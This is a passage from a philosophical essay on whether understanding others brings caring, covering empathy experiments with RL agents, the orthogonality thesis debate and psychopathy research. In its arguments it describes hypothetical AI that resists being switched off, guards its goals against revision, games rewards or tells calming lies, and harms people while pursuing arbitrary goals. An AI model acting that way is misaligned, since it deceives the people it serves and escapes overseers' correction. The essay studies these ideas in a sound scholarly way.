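Here *s* is the energy level, and *P*\* says how desirable that level is, 0.95 for High and 0.05 for Low. So a High level gives a drive of about 0.05 and a Low level a drive of about 3. In some conditions, Yoshida and Man coupled the two agents by adding the Partner's drive to the Possessor's own, multiplied by a weight *w* of 0.5:

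$$D = D_{\text{possessor}} + w\,D_{\text{partner}}$$

| Possessor's energy | Partner's energy | Possessor's drive without coupling | Possessor's drive with coupling |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| High | Low | 0.05 | 1.55 |
| Low | High | 3.00 | 3.02 |
| Low | Low | 3.00 | 4.49 |

Suppose that the Possessor has just eaten and the Partner is hungry. Without coupling, the Partner's hunger adds nothing to the Possessor's drive, so passing the food would gain the Possessor nothing and leave it with a 10% risk of going hungry, an expected loss of about 0.3. With coupling, the Partner's hunger adds about 1.5 to the Possessor's drive. Passing the food removes nearly all of that, for a net gain of about 1.2. For an agent that looks only one step ahead, helping is worthwhile at any coupling weight above 0.1. When both agents are hungry, the Possessor gains about 2.9 by eating and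 1.5 by passing, so it feeds itself first.

Yoshida and Man compared four conditions and ran each one 20 times. An episode could last at most 2,000 steps.

| Condition | Observes the Partner's energy | Has coupled drive | What the Possessor learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | No | Rarely passed food |
| Cognitive empathy | Yes | No | Rarely passed food |
| Affective empathy | No | Yes | Passed food often, without knowing when the Partner needed it |
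| Full empathy | Yes | Yes | Passed food more often when the Partner was hungry |

Episodes became long only in the two conditions with coupling. If the Possessor never shares, a Partner that starts with High energy lasts about 20 steps on average, ten before its energy falls and ten after.

They then made the task harder. In one version, the Possessor had to carry food from one end of a row of five positions to the Partner at the other. In another, both agents moved around a field, and either could have an accident that left it unable to move until its companion brought food. In both versions, agents helped with coupling, but not with observation alone or with neither kind of empathy. In one example, an agent collected a pellet and carried it to a stranded companion, which could then move again.

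Real animals can't read each other's energy levels directly, so Yoshida and Man also had the Possessor work them out. Every agent displayed an "expression", five numbers that depended on its energy in a fixed but complicated way. The Possessor learned to recover its own energy level from its own expression, and then applied what it had learned to the Partner's. In the task with five positions, the agents survived for the following numbers of steps on average, with 95% confidence intervals:

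| | Cognitive | Affective | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned to read expressions | 342 ± 36 | 2,147 ± 558 | 2,812 ± 368 |
| Did not learn to read expressions | 295 ± 26 | 1,628 ± 795 | 1,182 ± 791 |

A Partner that starts at the ideal energy level and never eats runs out of energy after about 333 steps, so the Partners of Possessors with only cognitive empathy survived about as long as they would have with no help. Learning to read expressions improved results clearly in the full condition. Yoshida and Man were surprised that coupled agents did fairly well without it, which hadn't happened in the food-sharing task. They suggest this may be because energy varies continuously in this version, but say more experiments are needed to understand the result.

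The method works because both agents produce expressions in the same way. A robot that understood hunger through its own low battery might read another robot's needs well but have nothing in itself to compare with a widow's grief.

### Knowing of a need without helping

In the cognitive condition, Yoshida and Man's agents had needs of their own and knew about the Partner's needs, but they didn't help. Their *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024), an earlier version of the work with the same main result, concludes that helping takes "some form of intrinsic motivation beyond each individual's homeostasis".

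That result supports the separability objection, but it was predictable, because Yoshida and Man's own analysis of the food-sharing task shows that an uncoupled Possessor always does best by eating. The experiment mainly confirms that the agents learned what the rewards favoured. It also illustrates the objection clearly, since the cognitive and full conditions give the Possessor the same information and differ only in whether the Partner's hunger enters its drive. If that hunger had a weight of −0.5, the same information would help the Possessor keep the Partner hungry.

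A defender of the necessity claim could say that these agents didn't understand hunger, because they are tiny networks that received a number. The experiment with expressions partly answers this objection. The Possessor understood the Partner's state through its own, which is close to what people mean by putting oneself in another's place, yet it still let the Partner starve unless the drives were coupled. The defender can fairly reply that much was still missing, but would have to say which missing part would have produced concern.

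The results are weaker evidence against Christov-Moore and colleagues, because the agents were vulnerable but had no stake in survival. By Christov-Moore and colleagues' definition, an agent is mortal only if nothing outside it can restart it, and Yoshida and Man's agents began another episode after each one ended. The Possessor also lost no reward when an episode ended. A Possessor that always eats has a constant drive, so it receives a reward of zero at every step, and if training counts nothing after the end, as is usual, ending is worth zero too. Like the agent on the ledge, it had no reason to prefer a long life.

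The agents were also short-sighted. On the field, an agent might later need rescuing by the companion it had saved, which is the kind of mutual dependence Christov-Moore and colleagues have in mind. But each agent had an accident only about once in 2,000 steps, and training discounted rewards by 1% a step, so a reward 2,000 steps away counted for about two billionths of an immediate one. A fair test of their argument would need agents that look much further ahead and can't start again.

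The coupled Possessor may care only about reducing its own discomfort, and not about the Partner. People who find suffering distressing sometimes cross the road to avoid a beggar. If the Possessor could have stopped reading the Partner's expression, that might have lowered its drive as effectively as bringing food, and with less effort. Yoshida and Man gave it no such option, so their experiments can't distinguish concern for the Partner from a wish to relieve its own distress.

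Their formula also suggests that an agent doesn't need to be vulnerable to help. If the formula includes only the Partner's drive and not the Possessor's own, passing food to a hungry Partner brings the same gain of about 1.5, and the Possessor no longer risks anything, so an agent that never went hungry would be a more dependable nurse. Anyone who denies that such a nurse could care must take caring to mean something besides reliably acting for another's good, such as feeling for the patient or giving something up for her.

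Yoshida and Man chose the weight of 0.5, and the agents could not change it. Their experiments don't test whether a more intelligent agent that could revise its own drives would give the Partner's hunger more weight or less.

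## Whether greater intelligence brings moral concern

According to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, intelligence alone doesn't determine whether a more intelligent agent that could revise its own drives would come to care more about others, less, or as much as before. Bostrom describes intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary", so that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end. One of his examples is an AI whose only goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines.

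The words "more or less" allow for a few exceptions. A very simple system couldn't store a complicated goal, and an intelligent system that urgently wanted to be unintelligent wouldn't stay intelligent for long.

Bostrom finds support for the thesis in Hume's view that beliefs can't move anyone to act without a desire. If Hume is right, a machine could learn that a flood is about to reach a village, and even that it ought to warn people, and still do nothing. Bostrom argues that the thesis could hold even if Hume is wrong and some beliefs motivate by themselves, because a strong enough desire for something else could outweigh them. A very intelligent machine might also never form such beliefs, or it might work so differently from a person that nothing in it corresponds to a belief or a desire.

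The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about all his future pain except pain on Tuesdays. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache on Wednesday, even though he knows he will mind the agony when it comes. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom says only that the man needn't be unintelligent, and takes no position on whether the preference is irrational. The man could plan superbly, for example by scheduling all his operations for Tuesdays. Anyone who thinks intelligence includes seeing what is worth wanting will disagree, so Bostrom's thesis depends heavily on how he defines intelligence.

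According to the orthogonality thesis, an agent's intelligence doesn't determine its final goals. The thesis is compatible with greater intelligence bringing moral knowledge. In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung (2024) accepts that a superintelligence might give the best answers to moral questions and write the best ethics papers, but it might still not want to do what the papers recommend. Evidence that machines reason well about right and wrong therefore doesn't refute the thesis.

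### Armstrong's narrower version

Armstrong (2013) argues in *General Purpose Intelligence* that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal. He doesn't think this holds for literally every goal, because some goals refer to the agent's own intelligence, such as the goal of becoming much less efficient, and others are too complicated to use. An agent that needed twenty years to check what its goal was could hardly act intelligently. For machines that people could actually build, he argues only that high intelligence puts very little constraint on their goals.

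Armstrong begins with AIXI, an ideal agent that pursues whatever reward it receives and so can have any goal that someone can measure. He also imagines a similar agent designing a machine that, unlike AIXI, could exist in the real world. The agent would make that machine as good as possible at achieving the agent's goal, whatever that was. Someone who says that no intelligent machine could have a certain goal must also say that a whole society, with a million years and every incentive, would fail to build a machine with that goal.

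Armstrong then argues that developers could presumably give a machine of human ability any goal that some person has had, from a saint's to a serial killer's. Threats extend the range further, since a man with a gun to his head may put all his skill into filing papers he cares nothing about. Armstrong suggests combining the threatener and the threatened in one machine, with a simple part that measures progress towards a goal and punishes failure, and an intelligent part whose goal is to avoid punishment.

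His best argument concerns superintelligence. Suppose someone builds an "oracle", a superintelligent machine that only answers questions about what would happen. A poisoner of ordinary ability describes ten plans, asks which would kill the most people, and carries out that one. The poisoner and the oracle together act as a superintelligent system with the poisoner's goal. Anyone who thinks all superintelligences must share one morality therefore has to say that nobody could build such an oracle.

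A defender of the necessity claim could accept that consequence, because an oracle that understood people would see why the poisoner was asking and refuse to answer. But every superintelligence has to predict the results of bad plans, if only to avoid them. Armstrong finds it hard to believe that a machine would lose this skill as soon as its goals changed.

The argument from AIXI is less useful against the necessity claim because it depends on defining intelligence as skill at collecting reward, and defenders of the claim reject that definition.

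### Whether evidence and ethics share a root

In *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, the philosopher Peter Railton (2020) describes sensitivity to ethical concerns as a reliable capacity to detect ethically relevant features of a situation and respond to them appropriately. In a passage that Dung quotes, Railton suggests that this capacity and the capacity to respond to evidence may have a common root. If they do, it would be hard to remove the ethical capacity from a highly intelligent machine without seriously damaging its general problem-solving.

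Dung reports that Railton draws partly on evidence about cognitive deficits in psychopaths. Railton also cites animal learning in an abstract for *The Descent of Moral Sentiment*. He says that foraging animals build models of their surroundings that are evaluative as well as descriptive. A mouse's model of a field, for instance, would mark a tree where an owl lives as dangerous as well as tall.

A mouse's model of the world can include the fact that a tree is dangerous for the mouse, and many other values of this kind, without including anything that matters to anyone else. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) doesn't rule this out. It argues that evolved intelligence is never free of values, because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. It concludes that stories about superintelligences with bizarre goals are highly unrealistic. At most, this shows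 that evolution doesn't produce arbitrary goals. An evolved animal can still lack concern for others, as crocodiles presumably do for the wildebeest they eat.

Railton's suggestion is stronger because it specifically concerns ethical features. Dung replies that Railton confuses skill at moral reasoning with having moral goals. If a machine's only final goal is to make paperclips, as in Bostrom's best-known example, no amount of skill at moral reasoning gives it a motive to do anything else.

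This reply doesn't fully answer Railton's point, because the capacity he defines includes responding appropriately. A machine that noticed a drowning child and walked on would lack it. Railton can accept that detecting and responding are different and still think they normally develop together. Dung allows that if they did, a superintelligence would very probably be moral, although the orthogonality thesis would remain literally true.

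Dung also says that undermining the thesis would require showing that an agent can't acquire certain problem-solving abilities without having certain final goals. He thinks reinforcement learning gives some reason to doubt that abilities depend on goals in this way. Developers can train a system to maximise almost any reward, however pointless, and some game-playing systems have learned to move in circles indefinitely because this earned points.

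This evidence depends on Dung's assumption that a system's final goal is whatever earned it reward in training, which isn't always true. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) mentions a simple agent, trained on a game with keys and chests, that may come to collect keys for their own sake and neglect the chests. The example counts against Dung's assumption but doesn't support Railton's view, since the goal of collecting keys is no more moral than the goal of scoring points.

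Dung leaves open whether developers could train the very broad abilities of a superintelligence with just any reward, so Railton may still be right that they could not. Perhaps no machine could learn to comfort a frightened patient from rewards that ignored how the patient felt. But a reward for calming the patient would favour whatever calmed him, including a convincing lie about his chances.

### Whether a general intelligence would question its goals

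Müller and Cannon (2021) argue in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* that people who warn about superintelligence use the word "intelligence" in two senses. When they say a superintelligence would escape human control, they mean a general intelligence like a person's, only greater. When they say it could have any goal, they mean an instrumental intelligence, which finds ways to reach a given goal and never examines the goal itself.

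Müller and Cannon imagine a far more capable version of AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go. According to the usual warnings about AI, such a program would realise that it can't win if someone turns it off, and that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent to lose. To think of this, it must consider the world beyond the board. Müller and Cannon ask why it would then never realise that some things are more important than winning at Go. People question their goals. For example, an adult playing chess with a child may decide to let the child win.

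They accept that the thesis holds for instrumental intelligence and that a capable instrumental machine could do great damage. But they think any machine general enough to endanger humanity would also be able to ask whether it should do so.

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, agrees that a superintelligence could ask whether its goal is the right one. He isn't sure how often it would, but he thinks the answer would rarely change its goal. Suppose the machine covering a desert with mirrors asks whether it would be better to protect the people who live there. It can judge what is better only by the number of mirrors. Adopting the new goal would mean leaving gaps for houses and having fewer mirrors, so it keeps the old one. Dung compares this to a footballer who wants his team to win. The footballer has a reason to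 keep that goal, since without it he might join the other side.

Häggström describes one exception, in which a more powerful AI threatens to destroy everything the machine has made unless it adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems. The machine would then get more mirrors by giving up its goal of making them. Bostrom adds that an agent might adopt the goal of keeping its promises because partners who could inspect its goals would then trust it. A machine could come to value honesty for its own sake this way. But it would have adopted that goal because its partners wanted it to, and other partners, such as a gang of thieves, might want it to adopt a different one.

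Häggström also distinguishes being able to consider a claim from being able to conclude that it is true. A very intelligent agent can consider whether the moon is made of green cheese, but is less likely than a stupid one to believe it. If "better" means "leading to more wins at Go", it is false that keeping a promise is better than breaking it, everything else being equal, and the program's intelligence would lead it to reject the claim. But this is an odd way to understand the word. When a vegetarian tells a butcher that it would be better not to kill animals, he doesn't take her to be talking about his profits. Häggström anticipates this objection and replies that even if the program understood "better" as people do, it could ask why it should care.

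Dung has a harder time explaining why people change their deepest goals. He suggests that people don't know clearly what they want, whereas the machine does, and he compares its dedication to that of an addict who robs his mother to buy heroin. The comparison is unfortunate, since many addicts wish they didn't want the drug. He also suggests that people's real final goals may be biological drives, such as the drive to eat, which they don't revise. But a hunger striker can put a cause above eating, and it is unclear why eating should count as his more fundamental goal. Dung's other suggestion, that machines may differ from people in this respect, is more plausible.

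Häggström admits that part of his case is circular. When the biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked why a paperclip maximiser couldn't discover a worthier goal and switch to it, Häggström answered that such a machine would never really have had paperclips as its final goal, which means that no machine that changed its goal could count as evidence against him.

A more recent objection is that rational agents have no need to protect their goals. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) argues that an agent is instrumentally irrational when it fails to take the means to goals it currently has, so an agent that has given up a goal isn't irrational for no longer pursuing it. This is persuasive when a goal fades, as a boy's ambition to be a goalkeeper might, but less so when giving up the goal takes a deliberate step, such as editing a file, because the machine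 would take that step while mirrors were still its goal. Even if the objection succeeds, it gives the machine no reason to replace mirrors with people rather than with anything else.

*Architectural Wisdom* (2026) argues that intelligence only pursues the goal it is given, and that questioning the goal takes wisdom. One reason it gives is that the orthogonality thesis would be false if intelligence implied wisdom. This reason can't persuade Müller and Cannon, who doubt that the thesis holds for general intelligence.

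### Whether moral truth would motivate a superintelligence

Häggström's machine has no standard except its own goal, but there may be a standard that doesn't depend on anyone's goals. The argument from moral truth runs as follows:

1. Some moral claims are objectively true, whatever anyone thinks of them. This is moral realism.
2. A superintelligence would find out which ones are true.
3. Anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something is thereby motivated to do it. This is moral internalism.
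4. So a superintelligence would be motivated to act morally.

Häggström calls the combination of premises a "Tall Order" and doubts that it is true, but he concedes that if it were, most of his reply to Müller and Cannon would fail. *Against Coercion* (2026) argues more hopefully that if moral realism is true and a future AI is a genuine moral agent, the AI will adopt the objective values whether or not its designers want it to. But the paper also says that people deserve blame because they can break moral laws. If a genuine moral agent can break these laws, realism doesn't guarantee that the AI will behave well.

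Dung cites a large 2020 survey of metaethicists, the philosophers who study the nature of morality. About 65% accepted or leaned towards realism, and 26% towards anti-realism. On internalism, 41% were for and 45% against. So at most about 41% can have favoured both realism and internalism, and the figure would be about 27% if the two views were unrelated. Dung thinks realists are more likely than other philosophers to reject internalism, which would put the figure below 27%.

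Many internalists also hold a weaker view than the argument needs. Some think that moral judgments motivate only people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and a superintelligence might be neither. *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) defines internalism as requiring "at least a minimal motivation", which other motives could outweigh. A student who judges that she ought to visit her grandmother may feel some motivation to go but choose the beach instead. The machine in the desert could have a slight motive to spare a house and still put a mirror there.

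Dung then grants the strong version of internalism and argues that the conclusion still doesn't follow. He uses the standard example of the amoralist, someone who understands morality very well, perhaps even a professor of moral philosophy, but doesn't care about it. Internalists don't usually deny that such a person could exist, only that she is making a genuine moral judgment when she says that lying is wrong.

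Dung reads internalism as a claim about what counts as a moral judgment, not a prediction that reasoning will change anyone's motives. Every husband is married by definition, but calling a bachelor a husband doesn't make him married. Similarly, a superintelligence could say that killing is wrong and then turn everyone into paperclips. Dung remarks that it would be no comfort for an internalist to conclude that the superintelligence hadn't sincerely judged killing to be wrong, as an internalist would have to.

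The reply is a good answer to anyone who hopes that intelligence will make machines safe. If moral judgment requires motivation, intelligence without that motivation can't guarantee moral judgment, and the second premise fails.

Even a superintelligence that acted on moral truth might not protect people. Häggström considers the possibility that the true morality is to maximise pleasure. A machine that acted on it might rebuild all available matter, including human bodies, into whatever feels the most pleasure per kilogram. On that assumption, the machine would be acting morally while treating each person's life as replaceable.

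### What the unmoved machine lacks

Dung's reply supports more of the necessity claim than it may seem to. Suppose realism and strong internalism are both true. Then "killing is wrong" is true, but an unmoved machine can't sincerely judge that killing is wrong, and presumably it can't know something it can't judge. A decent person would therefore know something the machine doesn't. Defenders of the necessity claim wanted to say this about the machine that knew everything about the drowned fisherman and was indifferent to his death.

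Dung says that the machine's failure to make moral judgments has nothing to do with its intelligence. Whether he is right depends on why it fails, which internalists explain in different ways. One explanation is that the amoralist says moral words without meaning them, like a witness who swears an oath she intends to break. Another is that she uses "wrong" only to report what other people call wrong, as an atheist might explain which foods are sinful in a neighbour's religion. Neither need involve a failure of understanding, since the witness understands oaths and the atheist may know more about the religion's food rules than most believers. But some internalists say that amoralists lack moral concepts or aren't fully competent with moral words, and those are failures of understanding in the ordinary sense.

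A comparison with humour may help. Suppose a man has never found anything funny but has learned to predict which jokes will make an audience laugh. He can explain why they work and writes them for a living. Most people would say that he doesn't get the jokes. He has missed no fact about them if being funny is just a matter of making people laugh, but he has missed something if some jokes are funny regardless of how anyone reacts and nobody can recognise this without being amused.

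What the unmoved machine lacks therefore depends on which view of morality is correct:

| View of morality | What the unmoved machine lacks |
|---|---|
| Realism with strong internalism | Knowledge of a moral truth, as well as motivation |
| Realism without internalism | Only motivation, since it can know that killing is wrong |
| Anti-realism | Motivation or a moral attitude, since there is no objective moral truth to miss |

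Defenders of the necessity claim need both moral realism and strong internalism to say that every indifferent machine has missed a moral fact. Going by the survey, only a minority of specialists accept both. Specialists' opinions don't settle whether the two views are true, but defenders can't treat them as common ground.

Even if they are right, the missing knowledge needn't affect how well the machine solves problems. The machine could still predict who will weep at the fisherman's funeral and write a moving eulogy. If Nagel's argument for altruism worked, it would strengthen their case by showing that the indifferent machine also reasons inconsistently.

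### What is possible and what is likely

Bostrom's thesis concerns which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible. He notes that it doesn't imply that giving a superintelligence a chosen goal would be easy in practice. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) states the thesis as the claim that training a very capable system doesn't guarantee that it values human welfare. Most systems trained in the usual ways may still value it.

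Häggström, developing a suggestion by Armstrong, compares a machine's changing goals to a path that may eventually settle in one place. The path could settle almost anywhere if the orthogonality thesis is right, but in only one place if the argument from moral truth is right. There might instead be a limited number of such places, some good for people and some terrible, in which case developers would need to start the machine near a good one.

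The April 2026 forum post *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* accepts that almost any combination of intelligence and goals is possible, but argues that some are more likely than others. It argues that when agents compete and improve themselves, those whose goals favour becoming more intelligent have an advantage. The final result would be the pursuit of intelligence itself, rather than human morality or an arbitrary goal such as making paperclips. If this is right, intelligence and goals don't vary independently in practice, but this doesn't make anyone safer.

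There is better evidence that present systems tend towards moral behaviour. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* describes giving a language model the goal of curing cancer as quickly as possible. The model replied that it shouldn't pursue this at all costs, and cited competing aims such as saving lives and preventing suffering. The paper argues that no known case of an AI learning the wrong goal comes close to what a catastrophe would require. But a goal given in a prompt isn't a final goal, and an amoralist could list the same considerations.

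Myers and Everett (2026), in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, cite evidence that more capable current AI systems tend to agree more with human moral intuitions. They attribute this mainly to deliberate safety training. Similarly, if the law required faster cars to have better brakes, speed and braking would be correlated, but a faster engine wouldn't improve the brakes. Intelligence may still contribute, because a model can't learn to avoid humiliating people unless it can recognise humiliation.

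### What people expect of an intelligent machine

Myers and Everett also tested whether people expect a more intelligent machine to be more moral. They ran nine studies with 3,895 participants, mostly in Britain. In one, 362 people read either about a man called Tom or about an AI called OmegaAI, whose intelligence a breakthrough raised from very low to superhuman. The researchers told participants to think of intelligence only as the ability to achieve whatever goals one has, which is close to Bostrom's sense. Participants rated Tom or OmegaAI before and after the change on a seven-point scale, and the ratings rose by roughly these amounts:

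| | Tom | OmegaAI |
|---|---|---|
| Moral competence, such as understanding moral norms | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| Moral motivation, such as wanting to avoid harm and help others | 0.8 | 1.8 |

People expected a more capable machine to understand morality better, which the orthogonality thesis allows. They also expected it to care more, which doesn't follow from greater capability. They expected greater capability to increase caring more in the AI than in the man. Myers and Everett suggest that people see morality as natural in humans but think a machine would have to work it out.

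The increase may partly reflect how unintelligent the machine was at the start. Such a machine can hardly be motivated to help anyone, and Bostrom himself says that very unintelligent systems may be unable to have complex motivations. But in two of the pilot studies, the AI began at about the level of current models, and participants still rated it as more moral after its intelligence increased. The measure of motivation is also imperfect, because one of its three questions was about how fair and unbiased the agent was. People might expect a more capable machine to make fewer biased decisions without thinking that it cares about anyone.

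Expecting a machine to be moral did not always make people feel safe. In the last study, participants thought that greater intelligence would make OmegaAI both more trustworthy and more dangerous. Myers and Everett worry that if people believe intelligence produces morality, they will see less need for the safety training that makes current systems behave well.

People also inferred intelligence from morality. When the breakthrough made Tom or OmegaAI more moral instead of more intelligent, participants raised their intelligence ratings by about half a point for Tom and a full point for OmegaAI. In another study, participants rated an immoral Tom as less intelligent than an equally immoral AI. This gives the necessity claim some support from ordinary thinking, although the researchers had defined morality partly as knowing the right thing to do, which already sounds like a kind of intelligence.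 The results also don't show that morality is part of what people mean by "intelligence", because people may only be treating it as a sign of intelligence.

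## Whether knowing and caring come apart in people and AI systems

Participants in Myers and Everett's studies expected a more intelligent agent to care more about others. If understanding other minds and caring about them depend on each other, anyone who is badly impaired in one should also be impaired in the other. Psychologists call it a dissociation when someone lacks one ability but keeps another.

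A single dissociation, in which someone has one ability but lacks another, is weak evidence that the two abilities are separate. After a stroke, a man might be able to draw a house but not a bicycle because bicycles are harder to draw. If another patient can draw bicycles but not houses, difficulty can't explain both cases, and the two abilities probably depend on partly different things. This pattern is called a double dissociation. For understanding and caring, it would consist of some people who understand others without caring about them, and other people who care about others without understanding them well.

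Even a double dissociation shows only that each ability can exist without the other in the people tested, not that it can develop without the other. A swindler who reads people well but doesn't care about them, for example, may have needed to care about people as a child to learn how to read them.

### Psychopathy

Psychopathy is a personality disorder whose signs include callousness, manipulation, impulsive behaviour and a lack of guilt. Researchers often measure it with a checklist of 20 traits and habits, scored from interviews and records. Railton's view that moral and general intelligence share a root draws partly on psychopaths' cognitive deficits, but psychopaths score only slightly lower than other people on intelligence tests. *Untangling intelligence, psychopathy, personality disorders, & conduct problems* (Sanchez de Ribera, Kavish and Boutwell, 2018) pooled 105 correlations from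 27,094 people and found a correlation of −0.07 between psychopathy and intelligence. With that correlation, someone more psychopathic than about 84% of people should have an IQ about one point below average.

A defender of the necessity claim can reply that IQ tests contain almost nothing about the value of life. It matters more whether psychopaths know that hurting people is wrong.

In 1995 the psychologist James Blair gave ten psychopaths and ten other patients in British secure hospitals a task devised for children. From about the age of three, children say that talking in class is fine if the teacher allows it, but that hitting another child is wrong even if the teacher allows it. They treat the rule about talking as a convention and the rule about hitting as moral. The psychopaths distinguished much less between the two kinds of rule, and they seldom mentioned the victim when they explained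 why hitting was wrong.

Oddly, the psychopaths tended to say that everything they were asked about, even talking in class, would be wrong with permission, rather than that hitting would be fine with it. Blair suggested that they wanted to seem reformed. Levy (2013), in *Psychopaths and blame*, notes that they could equally regard every rule as moral.

In *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012) told 109 imprisoned offenders that half of the acts on a list were wrong regardless of the rules, and asked them to identify which ones. This removed the incentive to answer in ways that made themselves look good. Total psychopathy scores didn't predict how accurately the offenders answered.

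Levy thinks the new version of the test doesn't measure whether psychopaths can tell moral wrongs from other broken rules, though its results look like good evidence that they can. The offenders had to say what most people would call wrong, which an anthropologist can do for a society whose morality she rejects. Telling them how many acts belonged in each group also made the task easier. Levy reports that intelligence accounted for 54% of the differences in their answers, as one would expect if they were working out how other people use moral words. Offenders who scored high on the emotional part of the checklist, which covers traits such as callousness, did do worse.

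Levy's argument relies only on the idea that knowing something requires believing it, not on moral internalism. He predicts that psychopaths with no reason to impress anyone would deny that some moral rules bind them. If he is right, psychopaths lack some moral knowledge, even if moral judgments don't always motivate people. Defenders of the necessity claim could then drop strong internalism, at least for psychopaths, but they would still need moral realism.

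Other studies of moral judgment have mostly found small differences linked to psychopathy. Many use the story of Heinz, who can't afford a drug that might save his wife from cancer. Researchers ask why he should or shouldn't steal it, and count appeals to universal principles as more mature than fear of prison. They also use dilemmas in which killing one person would save several. *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?* (Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld, 2016) combined 23 studies and found that psychopathy correlated at only 0.10 with less mature reasoning and 0.16 with willingness to kill the one.

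*An examination of psychopathy's relationship with two indices of moral judgment* (Marshall, Watts and colleagues, 2017) reports a study of 191 American students. Its clearest result was that students with more selfish, uncaring and manipulative traits gave less mature reasons. The correlation was −0.29, or about 8% of the variation. Few of the students can have been as callous as Blair's patients, so the study may understate the link.

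*High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* comes closest to what the separability objection predicts. Among 102 students, psychopathic traits predicted whether a student said they would sacrifice someone, but not whether they thought the sacrifice was acceptable.

Psychopaths' moral judgments aren't entirely normal, however. Young, Koenigs and colleagues (2012) compared 20 criminal psychopaths with 25 non-psychopaths and found that the groups differed specifically in how they judged accidents. Suppose a woman sweetens a colleague's coffee from a jar marked "sugar", and the jar contains poison. Most people blame her a little although she meant well, and psychopaths blame her less. Their judgment may be fairer, but it suggests that the colleague's death matters less to them, even when they have nothing at stake.

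Psychopaths may also notice other people's points of view less readily. Drayton, Santos and Baskin-Sommers (2018), in *Psychopaths fail to automatically take the perspective of others*, showed 106 male prisoners pictures of a figure in a room with dots on the walls. Most people take longer to count the dots they can see if the figure can see a different number, apparently because they take in its view automatically. The more psychopathic men slowed down less, but answered as well as the others when asked what the figure could see. Critics of this task have found that an arrow slows people down much as a figure does, so the task may measure where people direct their attention more than whether they read minds. If it does measure perspective-taking, indifference makes people take another person's view less often without removing their ability to do so.

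Levy's other argument is even closer to the necessity claim. He thinks that psychopaths don't fully understand what a person is. A person has a past and plans for the future, and harming someone as a person means damaging a life of that kind. Psychopaths, he argues, are bad at imagining themselves in the past or future, so they don't grasp what makes such a life valuable. He concludes that when they harm someone, they can't intend it as harm to a person.

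If Levy is right, apparent indifference is partly a failure to understand. His argument fits an impulsive robber better than the swindler who telephoned the widower, because a swindler has to plan ahead and exploit his victim's fears about the future. Levy limits his conclusion to some psychopaths.

### Autism

Many psychologists have treated autism as the other half of a double dissociation. In 1985, Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith gave the Sally story to 20 autistic children, and 16 of them failed to say where Sally would look. Of 14 children with Down's syndrome, who scored lower on tests of mental age, 12 passed. But Blair later found that autistic children, including those who fail false-belief tasks, distinguish moral rules from conventions. The children who fail seem to know that hitting is worse than talking in class, even though they can't work out what Sally thinks.

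Jones, Happé and colleagues (2010), in *Feeling, caring, knowing*, looked for both knowing without caring and caring without knowing in a study of 96 boys aged 9 to 16. Boys with psychopathic tendencies were good at working out what others thought, but they reported less concern for victims of their own aggression. Autistic boys found it harder to work out what others thought, but reported about as much concern as other boys. Reporting concern isn't the same as helping, though a manipulative boy might have been expected to exaggerate his concern.

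The main criticism of this picture is that autistic people may not have a general difficulty with understanding minds. The sociologist Damian Milton, who is autistic, argued in 2012 that autistic and non-autistic people misread each other. On his account, a test written by non-autistic researchers measures how well someone understands non-autistic people. Morton Ann Gernsbacher and Melanie Yergeau added in 2019 that many of the original findings had failed to replicate, and that success on false-belief tasks depends heavily on language skills.

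Catherine Crompton and colleagues tested Milton's idea in 2020 by having 72 adults pass a story along chains of eight people. Chains of autistic people preserved as much of the story as chains of non-autistic people, and mixed chains lost more. In a larger study of 311 adults in 2025, the same group found no extra loss in mixed chains. The evidence that misunderstanding comes from mixing autistic and non-autistic people is therefore uncertain, but in both studies autistic people passed information to one another as well as non-autistic people did.

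These criticisms leave only part of the double dissociation. They cast doubt on measurements of autistic people's difficulty with understanding minds, but not on their concern for others. An autistic woman might miss a friend's hints of unhappiness, but drive across the country when the friend plainly says she is unhappy. Her case would still show that caring doesn't depend on quick mind-reading. But she does need to know that her friend is unhappy, so it wouldn't show that anyone could care about others without any awareness of their minds.

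### A man who could reason but not decide

Damasio's best-known patient is harder to reconcile with the separability objection. In 1985 Paul Eslinger and Damasio described EVR, an accountant who had an operation for a brain tumour at 35 and lost much of the tissue at the lower front of his brain, above the eyes. Afterwards his IQ was still above 120, but he went into business with a man his family had warned him about and went bankrupt, lost a series of jobs, and divorced his wife of 17 years. He remarried about a month after the divorce, and divorced again two years later. Choosing a restaurant could take him hours, as he compared menus, seating plans and atmosphere and drove past each place to see how busy it was.

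EVR still understood social life. In 1991 Jeffrey Saver and Damasio gave him problems about awkward situations. He listed many possible actions and predicted their consequences well, and his reasoning about Heinz was more mature than most adults'. At the end of one session, he said that after all this he still wouldn't know what to do.

Damasio thinks EVR had lost the feelings that normally mark options as good or bad before a person finishes comparing them. Patients with similar damage showed almost no bodily response when they simply looked at pictures of disasters and injuries. Damasio's group had EVR and other patients play a card game with four decks. Two decks paid $100 a card but cost $1,250 in occasional losses over every ten cards, and two paid $50 a card but cost only $250. Healthy players gradually moved to the $50 decks, for a net gain of $250 every ten cards, while the patients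 kept returning to the $100 decks, for a net loss of $250.

Patients may instead do badly at the card game because the losing decks start with a run of wins, so players have to unlearn a good first impression. When Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah reordered the cards in 2005 to remove the early wins, patients with similar damage did as well as healthy people. This doesn't explain the hours EVR spent choosing restaurants, but it makes the game weaker evidence for Damasio's theory.

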